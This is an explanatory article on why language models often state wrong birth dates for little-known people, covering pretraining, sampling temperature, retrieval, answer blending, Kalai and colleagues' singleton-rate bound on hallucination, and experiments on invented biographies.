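# How Language Models Recall Facts About Little-Known People, and Why Combining Answers Loses Them

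## How a language model comes to state a birth date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people use them to look up facts about other people. When asked for a birth date, a model often replies with an exact day, month and year. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. For a little-known person, meaning someone with only a handful of public documents about them, the date is often wrong, and the user can't tell from the wording of the reply.

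An obvious remedy is to gather more answers by asking the same model again, asking other models, or having the model read several web pages. This sometimes recovers the true date and sometimes replaces it with a plausible one that nobody has checked.

### An invented example

Marta Lindqvist is a fictional sculptor, and all the documents about her are fictional. Because she is invented, her true birth date, 14 November 1951, is beyond dispute. These are the only public documents relevant to that date.

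| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| One obituary | The full date, 14 November 1951 |
| An article of 3 March 1990 | Her age, 38 |
| An article of 20 December 1994 | Her age, 43 |
| A database | The birth year "1952", which its compilers got by subtracting 38 from 1990 |
| Three web directories | The full date "1 January 1952", which their software made out of the database's "1952" |

So sources give two accounts of the full date, where an account is one of several incompatible versions of a fact. The true account appears on one page, while the false one appears on three pages that all trace back to the same subtraction.

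### From text to weights

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a Stanford textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a date takes up several tokens.

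The probabilities come from a neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The main stage of training is pretraining. Developers feed the network running text, much of it from stored snapshots of the web, and have it predict every token in turn. After each prediction the training procedure looks up which token really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that this token would get a higher probability another time. The size of the error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token:

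loss = −log p(right token)

Suppose that the obituary is in the training text and the network has reached the words "Marta Lindqvist was born on". If we simplify by treating the day and month as one choice out of 365, a network with no information spreads its probability evenly, so the right day gets 1/365 and the loss is about 5.9 (using natural logarithms). If the network had given the right day a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.7. The correction therefore changes the weights to make 14 November more probable. Training then continues on trillions of other tokens, each with its own correction to the same weights, and unless her birth date appears again, none of those corrections is made to raise its probability.

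Training does not produce a list of facts that a developer could search for Lindqvist. A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from activation memory, the temporary internal states the model computes as it reads text. If a user corrects a chatbot by typing in Lindqvist's true birth date, the model can use the date for the rest of that conversation, but its weights don't change, so the correction doesn't help the next user.

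A model can encode a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes the two. A model has encoded a fact if it can supply it in its original context, for instance by finishing the obituary's sentence. It recalls the fact if it also produces it in answer to an ordinary question, such as "When was the sculptor Marta Lindqvist born?"

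### From weights to a date

A closed-book question is one that a model must answer without documents or search. When a user types one into a chat window, the software places it after the developer's standing instructions and splits the whole text into tokens. It turns each token into a list of numbers and runs the lists through the network, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

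Every choice constrains the ones after it. Once "1 January" stands in the reply, the network computes the year on the assumption that "1 January" belongs there. In this basic loop the program never compares the finished date with anything outside the text. (Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider, though the reasoning comes out of the same loop.)

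How the program picks a token explains why the same question can get different answers. It could always take the most probable token, and then identical input would always produce identical output. More commonly it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the network first gives each candidate token i a raw score uᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities like this:

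pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A low τ exaggerates existing differences in probability. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1.

The effect can be far more drastic with birthdays. Suppose a network gives 1 January a probability of 1 per cent, perhaps because many databases use it as a placeholder, and splits the remaining 99 per cent equally among the other 364 days. With the same weights, the program answers "1 January" 1 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 3.6 per cent at τ = 0.5 and 99.9 per cent at τ = 0.1. Someone who asked ten times at τ = 0.1 would almost certainly get the same birthday every time, even though the network had almost no information about it. Self-consistency, which is how often one model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, therefore depends on a software setting as well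 as on what the model has learned.

### Why a birth date is a hard fact

A model can infer much of what it writes about a person, at least roughly, from other facts about them. The surname Lindqvist points to Sweden. Press coverage from 1990 suggests she was an adult by then, which narrows down her birth year. But nothing else about her implies the day she was born. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to image recognition. Software can learn to sort photographs of pets into cats and dogs, but if each photograph were labelled with the pet's birthday, the software would keep making errors however advanced it was.

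There are also many ways to get a birth date wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If ten years are plausible, there are about 3,650 plausible full dates. A misspelt word conflicts with thousands of correct spellings in the training text, but "9 August 1951" is as well formed as "14 November 1951" and just as believable for a sculptor.

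A hallucination is a plausible but false statement made by a model. A model that lacks a fact can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". According to *Twin Worlds* (2026), even large models often fail to abstain when they should. *FactNet* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 63.4 per cent of English questions about dates and periods correctly and 34.2 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer only 2.4 per cent. Of the wrong answers of all kinds in that test, 28 per cent were date substitutions, such as a death date in place of a birth date. A model could make the same error with Lindqvist, whose true birth date appears only in an obituary, where a date of death is likely to be nearby.

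The training that follows pretraining may partly explain why models tend to answer rather than say they don't know. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Then they train it on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, adjusting the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the preferred reply to "What is malaria?" is an explanation, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible for malaria, but a model that also applied it to the birth dates of little-known sculptors would learn to invent them.

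Language models are less likely to recall a fact that appears in few training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of 2022, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about ten such documents to above 55 per cent on questions with about ten thousand. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Its accuracy fell markedly on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. They also checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people given the background text did best on those questions, so the models' difficulty lies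 in remembering the facts. The many facts that each appear in few documents make up the long tail. Although models have grown much larger since BLOOM, *PhantomBench* (2026) still treats it as well established that hallucinations cluster there.

### Looking the date up

Many chatbots can now search the web. This is a form of retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually web pages, for the model to read before it answers. The date can then come from a document instead of from parametric memory. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the search returned a relevant document, the model's accuracy depended much less on how often the fact appeared in its training data.

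Finding the pages that mention a rare name is often easy. The classic scoring method that Jurafsky and Martin describe gives a search word more weight when fewer documents contain it. The weight is log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. If "Lindqvist" occurs on seven pages out of a million, its weight is about 5.2, compared with 0.3 for a word that occurs on half of them, so all seven pages should rank at the top. BM25, a common refinement of the method, also adjusts for length, so if two pages have the same matching words, the shorter one scores higher. A directory entry of thirty words could therefore outrank a full obituary. Modern search engines use many other signals, but this kind of score measures how well a page matches the query, so a page with a false date can score as high as one with the true date.

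### Four places where versions blend

Blending is making one answer out of several samples, models or documents. It can happen during pretraining, which compresses many documents into one set of weights. Researchers have reproduced this deliberately. *Formality is Favored* (2024) describes models trained on biographies of fictional people. The texts differed in style and spelling and gave conflicting details, such as birth dates, to test which version the models would learn. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), two biographies of the same person differ in only one attribute. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses real disagreements between sources, such as the one over Mother Teresa's birth date, and reports that exposure to the more widespread account helps a model recall the fact. This puts Lindqvist's obituary at a disadvantage. Developers remove duplicate pages before training, but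 three directories with different layouts might well survive the filter and count three times. The model's answer doesn't show which page it came from.

Blending also happens when software asks a model the same question several times and combines the replies into one answer. Kalai and colleagues tested a cautious version of this on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when its two answers were inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Suppose a model gives Lindqvist's true birthday in 40 per cent of samples and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 days. Two samples will both be right 16 per cent of the time and will agree on a false day about 0.1 per cent of the time. The check therefore removes nearly all the errors, but also more than half of the correct answers. If the false answers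 cluster on 1 January instead, many of them will pass the check.

Different models' answers are probably less independent than they look, and a majority vote among them keeps whichever date most of them share, true or not. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections assembled by different groups and found that the number of documents supporting each trivia answer was strikingly similar across them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one model's training data is therefore probably rare in the others'. Models can still give different wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, each invented a different expansion. But when a false date is already on the web, several models can pick it up. The tendency of different models to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same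 answer, is called correlated errors.

Finally, a search puts retrieved pages together in the text that the model reads just before it answers. A search for Lindqvist could return the obituary, both articles, the database entry and all three directories, and the model would have to give one reply based on two full dates, a year alone and two ages. It might count how many pages give each date, or work out which birth dates fit the reported ages. In this case the user can at least open the pages and see that only one gives 14 November.

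## One researcher's birthday and the limit on learning facts stated once

Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which opens with the example of his birthday. On 11 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with about 600 billion parameters, for his birthday, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

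Three replies about one person can't show how often this happens. But all three dates differ, so the model probably spread its probability over many days. It gave a date every time, even though the prompt allowed it not to answer.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors with a mathematical argument that applies to any kind of network. They argue that pretraining would push a model towards making some false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. The proof has to account for models that never make errors, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that only recites true sentences from its training text. It has to show what a model must give up to avoid errors in these ways.

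### Sorting true statements from false ones

The argument starts with the task of judging whether statements are valid, which looks easier than writing them. For a person's birthday, the plausible statements might be "Marta Lindqvist's birthday is 14 November" and the same sentence with each of the other 364 days. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of errors. In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, a program receives one statement at a time and must label it valid or an error. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume has no errors. The other half are picked at random from the E errors, each with the same probability.

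With the birthdays of people it has never read about, a program can do no better than chance at this task.

Any language model can serve as the labelling program, since it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, and otherwise to label it an error. The threshold 1/E is the probability each false statement would have if the model wrote only falsehoods and favoured none of them. Write err_iiv for the share of statements that this rule mislabels, and err for the share of false statements when the model writes freely. Then

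err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements appear in the distribution of text it was trained on.

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. In the first, the rule labels a false statement valid. That statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2E), but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, so the model produces the falsehood at least twice as often as the rule mislabels it in the test.

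Now suppose the rule labels some true statements as errors because the model gives them too little probability, and that these statements make up 30 per cent of the training text. Half of the test comes from the training text, so the rule mislabels 15 per cent of the test this way. If δ is zero, low-probability statements must also make up 30 per cent of what the model writes. Nearly all of that 30 per cent must be false, because it includes at most V true statements, each with a probability of at most 1/E.

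Lindqvist's birthday gives a quick check. A model that has never seen the date and spreads its probability evenly gives each day 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore labels all 365 dates as errors. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is one half and twice that is 1. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

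### Estimating how many facts are missing

To turn this into a prediction about birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers. Exactly one is correct, chosen at random with equal odds and independently of the answers to other questions. Training consists of N examples, each pairing a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid. Some questions appear far more often than others, as Einstein's birthday does compared with Lindqvist's.

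The central step of the proof is in the supplement to the later version of the paper. If no training example answers a question, the finished model cannot depend on the answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the answer as if it were picked at random after training. The expected rate of mislabelling on that question is then exactly one half, whatever labels the model's probabilities have already fixed for the 365 dates. By the inequality above, the error rate must be roughly as large as the share of future answered examples whose answers the training text never gave. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

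A developer can't observe the missing mass directly but can estimate it as the share of samples that occur exactly once. This is called the Good-Turing estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and the idea goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose that five training examples give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, one gives Lindqvist's and one gives another sculptor's. Two of these ten examples are about someone who appears only once, so we estimate that 20 per cent of further examples will be about people not yet seen. This is reasonable because if we set aside one of the ten at random and treat it as new, the chance that the other nine don't mention the same person is two in ten.

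A singleton is a question that appears exactly once with an answer in the training data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. The rate estimates how many facts are missing from the data altogether, and the theorem's errors fall on those missing facts. In this idealised world, a model may learn Lindqvist's birthday perfectly from her one obituary, though real networks usually need to read a date many times to learn it.

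### The theorem and a worked example

Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper states that any training method will, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, produce a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E_min is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. In one example, the singleton rate is 0.20, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and there are a billion training examples.

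| Term | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sr | Estimated share of facts missing from the training data | 0.2000 |
| 2/E_min | Two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know") against 364 false ones | 0.0055 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Allowance for chance, since the singleton rate is only an estimate | 0.0050 |
| δ | Miscalibration | Depends on the model |

The error rate is therefore at least about 0.19 minus δ.

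The theorem also has an upper half. There is an efficient training method that produces a model with δ = 0 and, again with at least 99 per cent probability,

err ≤ sr − sr/(E_max + 1) + 13/√N

where E_max is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. With the same figures this comes to just under 0.20. The method memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions it abstains as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. For calibrated models, then, there is little room to raise the lower bound.

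The bound is useful only with a lot of data and many possible wrong answers. With a million examples instead of a billion, the allowance for chance grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate drops to about 0.08 minus δ. With ten thousand examples, the allowance is 0.90, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for true-or-false questions, where E_min is 1 and the second term alone equals 2.

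Birthdays were out of reach of the earlier result on which the theorem builds. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that with at least 99 per cent probability

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and the monofact rate is their name for the share of facts seen exactly once. They had in mind facts with vastly more false versions than true ones, such as who ate what, when, where and why. For birthdays, with 364 false statements to each true one, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which swamps a monofact rate of 0.20. The 2024 proof also left out questions and abstentions, both of which the 2025 theorem includes.

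A revised version of Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, opens with the abbreviation PGGB instead of Kalai's birthday. The theorem is now Theorem 3, but its terms are the same.

### Twenty per cent of what?

Both versions of the paper illustrate the theorem with a simpler claim, that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models, which have only been pretrained, should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This doesn't quite follow from the theorem, because N is the number of training examples, and a frequently repeated fact accounts for many of them.

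If a collection gives the birthdays of 200 people once and 800 people ten times each, 20 per cent of its birthday facts are singletons. The singleton rate is only 2.4 per cent, because it is the singletons' share of all 8,200 examples. A collection with 200 people who appear once and 80 who appear ten times each would have a singleton rate of 20 per cent, and 71 per cent of its birthday facts would be singletons.

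The error rate is weighted in the same way. It is the share of false replies when questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, so most questions are about people the text mentions often. A user who asks only about little-known people should expect a much higher error rate than the singleton rate suggests.

The figure of 20 per cent is hypothetical. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) presents the monofact rate as a simple statistic for estimating hallucination if the model is well enough calibrated. An outsider would need the training data to compute this rate, and companies seldom release that data for commercial models.

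### Which models the bound covers

Calibration is a term from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which they predict a 30 per cent chance of rain. The δ in the theorem measures a weaker form of calibration, since it compares totals at a single threshold.

Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose the statements above the threshold account for 80 per cent of the training text but only 70 per cent of what the model writes. Raising all their probabilities by a common factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. Since pretraining is designed to reduce the loss, it should make such an easy improvement. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 are consistent with this. The pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate well, but less well after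 reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out, though, that these tests measure calibration over the letters A to D, while their theory concerns whole statements.

With a large δ, the theorem no longer guarantees errors. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) consider a model that always replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 because people seldom write that sentence. A model that only recited its training text would have a δ about equal to the missing mass, so δ would cancel the singleton rate in the bound.

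The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial counterexample, a system that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The DeepSeek app runs a model that its developer has trained further for conversation, so the theorem can't by itself explain the three wrong birthdays. Kalai and colleagues add a second explanation for models like this one: most tests of language models reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

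Miscalibration does not make a model more truthful. If the only question were Lindqvist's birthday, and a model always answered "9 August" with complete certainty, δ would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, yet the model would be wrong every time.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, turn this point into a theorem within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must be innovative if facts are missing from its training data, and an innovative model hallucinates with high probability whether or not it is calibrated. For example, suppose the training text never gave a person's birthday. A model that spreads its guesses over all 365 days will be wrong 364 times in 365, and a model that always names the same day has the same chance of having picked a wrong one. More data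 doesn't help as long as the model keeps making new statements at the same rate. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only if it makes no statements outside its training data.

That conclusion depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true, an assumption Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala. The framework does not represent what statements mean, so it cannot account for a model that works out a new fact from old ones, such as Lindqvist's birth year from her reported ages.

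### Where real text departs from the theory

Lindqvist's case also breaks the assumption that the training data contain no errors. If the training text includes the three directories as well as the obituary, she is no longer a singleton and adds nothing to the singleton rate, even though a model would be more likely to get her date wrong than if it had been trained only on the obituary. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real text contains errors and that models repeat them. They reply that errors in the training data should raise the error rate, so the minimum proved for error-free data still holds.

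They give similar replies about two other simplifications. The theorem assumes that each fact can be written only one way, whereas a newspaper can print "14 November 1951" or "Nov. 14, 1951". It also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training text, an assumption they call unrealistic. They expect more errors in practice in both cases, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

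Models have often invented references to books and articles, which is harder to explain because few titles should be singletons. Authors and publishers repeat them on web pages, on CVs and in bibliographies. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation, the three models gave three different titles, all wrong, and none gave the right year.

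The *Nature* version suggests that the network itself may cause the errors, since it stores titles less reliably than a database would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a lower limit on the error rate. If so, a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee that a model will get a fact right, and the rate can't explain every invented date.

### Experiments on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 entries about real films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 entries. A generated entry counted as a hallucination if it matched no true entry. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to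 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose in roughly a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

The hallucination rate rose only half as fast as the monofact rate. This is compatible with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns warn against treating the result as a precise formula, since the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

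They then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, which included birth dates. Again, lower monofact rates went with less hallucination. Next they deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples. In one run with the smallest T5 model, at a monofact rate of about 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times each during the last part of training reduced the hallucination rate by roughly 40 per cent. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent.

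The improvement would not have helped someone asking about Lindqvist. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write biographies freely, and repetition made the models more likely to write about facts they had learned well. They also tested recall directly by giving the model a name and having it complete the birthday. Late repetition in the T5 run left the error rate on that test roughly unchanged, while ordinary training kept lowering it slowly. Miao and Kearns picked the repeated examples at random. They suspect that repeating the singletons would work better, but leave that to future work.

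Other researchers have since used the film experiment, partly because the experimenter knows the true distribution of facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses it to study training methods that protect private data. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment and found that the rate of new statements equalled the rate of false ones, as their theory predicts. They then trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a person and four language models judge whether each new text could be a review. The two rates again rose and fell together, though Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models.

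In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that follow-up work by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates their theory. That support is not fully independent. The journal version of Miao and Kearns's paper, published in February 2026, lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

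## Invented biographies: how many readings a birth date needs

In the idealised setting of Kalai and colleagues' theorem, a model can learn a birthday from a single appearance in the training text. To find out how many appearances a real network needs, researchers have to count them, but they can never be sure of finding every web page that gives a person's birth date. Several groups have therefore trained networks on biographies of invented people. Each time a network reads a text that states a fact counts as one exposure to that fact.

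Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built the collection of invented biographies that most later experiments copy or adapt. It covers 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. A program picks each attribute at random, independently of the others, except that the employer determines the city of work. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099 and days of the month from 1 to 28, which gives 67,200 possible dates, and nothing else about a person helps predict the date.

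Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the program draws each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and uses "she" after that.

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on everyone's biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them, so its answers had to come from the biographies. Only an exact match counted as correct.

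### One wording or several

In the basic version, each person has one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. A model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) read every biography 540 times and encoded the facts well enough to complete the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the held-out people correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also encoded the facts but failed to recall them after 1,350 readings.

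Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the text and left the network and the training settings as they were.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers, average of six attributes |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

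To see why, they trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the network's internal states at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a classifier could name the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the words directly before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The network had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, not to the person. A question contains the name but none of those sentences, so it lacks the text the network needs to recall the employer. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

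The model was more accurate on birth dates than it was on average. Even with one fixed biography per person, it gave the right date for 33 per cent of the held-out people, because the date always came right after the name.

Varied biographies of other people can also help a model answer questions about a person with only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and trained the model on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their own texts had not changed. Adding a general collection of encyclopaedia and book text instead did not have this effect, so the celebrities' biographies probably have to resemble the others in form.

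Recent studies that further trained existing models found similar results. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models could apply a fact and combine it with others more accurately when trained on varied examples than on one repeated statement. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), paraphrases helped more than repetition, though less so when the model processed more text between updates of its weights. Texts that presented the same knowledge from a different angle helped more than paraphrases of equal length.

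### How much a network can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, asked how much of this material fits into a network. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one date out of 67,200 takes log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. All the attributes of a person together, including a randomly assigned pronoun, take 47.6 bits. The capacity ratio R is the number of bits learned per parameter:

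R = [N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and P the number of parameters. p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on names and attributes, and the lower they are, the more bits it has learned. The measure counts partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed a birth date down to two equally likely days has learned 15 of the 16 bits, but still gives the wrong date half the time.

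With 1,000 exposures per person, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit. A network with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the attributes of roughly 4 million people at 1,000 exposures each, or 2 million at 100. These figures are for networks filled to capacity, so they do not mean that a person seen 100 times has an even chance of being remembered.

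At 2 bits per parameter, Lindqvist's birth date would take up the equivalent of eight parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. Lack of space alone can't explain why much larger models don't recall her birth date.

Competition from other text matters more. In another experiment, one eighth of the training text described people whom the model saw 100 times each, and the rest described people from a pool of 100 million, to imitate the many facts on the web that rarely recur. The model's capacity to store facts about the first group fell by a factor of 20. It did not fall when the rest of the text repeatedly described only 1,000 people. Putting a special marker before the first group's biographies, similar to a web page's domain name, reduced the loss from a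 factor of 20 to 2.

The pool of 100 million is also the group in this experiment that most closely resembles people with a single obituary. Allen-Zhu and Li say each person in it appeared 0.2 times or less on average. The proportions they describe seem to imply an average of up to 1.4. The 200,000 people seen 100 times each account for 20 million biographies, and seven times as many, or 140 million, spread over 100 million people is 1.4 each. Whichever figure is right, the model learned a negligible amount about them.

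### Stages of learning

A network learns such facts at an uneven rate. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with about 44 million parameters through its training on similar biographies. They never repeated a biography, and they tested the model on each person's facts in wordings it had not read.

Very early in training, the model learned how common each value is overall, such as how often each birth date occurs. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser who knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, which lasted longer almost in proportion to the number of people.

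Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau the network was building the connections that carry information from a person's name to the place where it predicts the attribute. Until these exist, the training correction for a wrong birth date spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name. To test this explanation, they gave a new model the attention patterns (which determine how much each word draws on the others) from a trained one, and the plateau disappeared.

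Showing a network some people more often than others can shorten the plateau, but it slows the learning of the rarest people afterwards. Zucchet and colleagues varied the frequencies by a power law, in which the person at rank r appears in proportion to 1/r^α. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the thousandth person appears about 126 times less often than the first. The frequent people help the network build the connections sooner, and it can then use those connections for everyone. After the plateau, the network learns the rarest people most slowly, and they take longer the more uneven the distribution is. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally gave better results than any fixed distribution they tried.

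### Invented people among real web pages

Commercial models are trained on biographies scattered among other text. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web pages, for a total of a billion tokens. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. A model with 42.5 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent between about 10 and 100 exposures. When a similar model was trained only on biographies, recall rose most steeply at about two to four exposures.

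These counts probably make recall look easier than it is. Lu and Zhang prompted the model with a sentence from its training templates and did not test differently worded questions. Their main measure checked only the first token of the answer.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that at first seems to contradict this. When 320,000 biographies were mixed into web text and made up 20 per cent of the total, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. When the share was above 30 per cent, models of the same size began to learn the biographies after far less training.

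The two results are easier to reconcile if one counts how much other text separates the exposures. In Gu and colleagues' long run, a given biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens, while in Lu and Zhang's mixture, a person with 64 exposures appeared about once every 16 million. Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the network's limited capacity. Training favours whatever reduces the loss most for the capacity it uses, and learning a biography that appears too rarely reduces the loss less than using that capacity to improve on ordinary web text. Consistent with this, their models remembered more biographies in total when the researchers removed some at random, because the rest then appeared more often.

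Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found the same dependence in larger models. They inserted texts, including biographies with birthdays, up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When a text was inserted the same number of times, models trained on 100 billion tokens memorised it better than models trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget inserted text if it did not appear again later in training.

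### A single obituary

A model that reads Lindqvist's obituary once, somewhere among trillions of tokens, is therefore unlikely to learn that she was born on 14 November 1951. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that a model does not retain what it read about individuals before the end of the plateau. If it reads the obituary after that, it may still forget the date during the rest of training.

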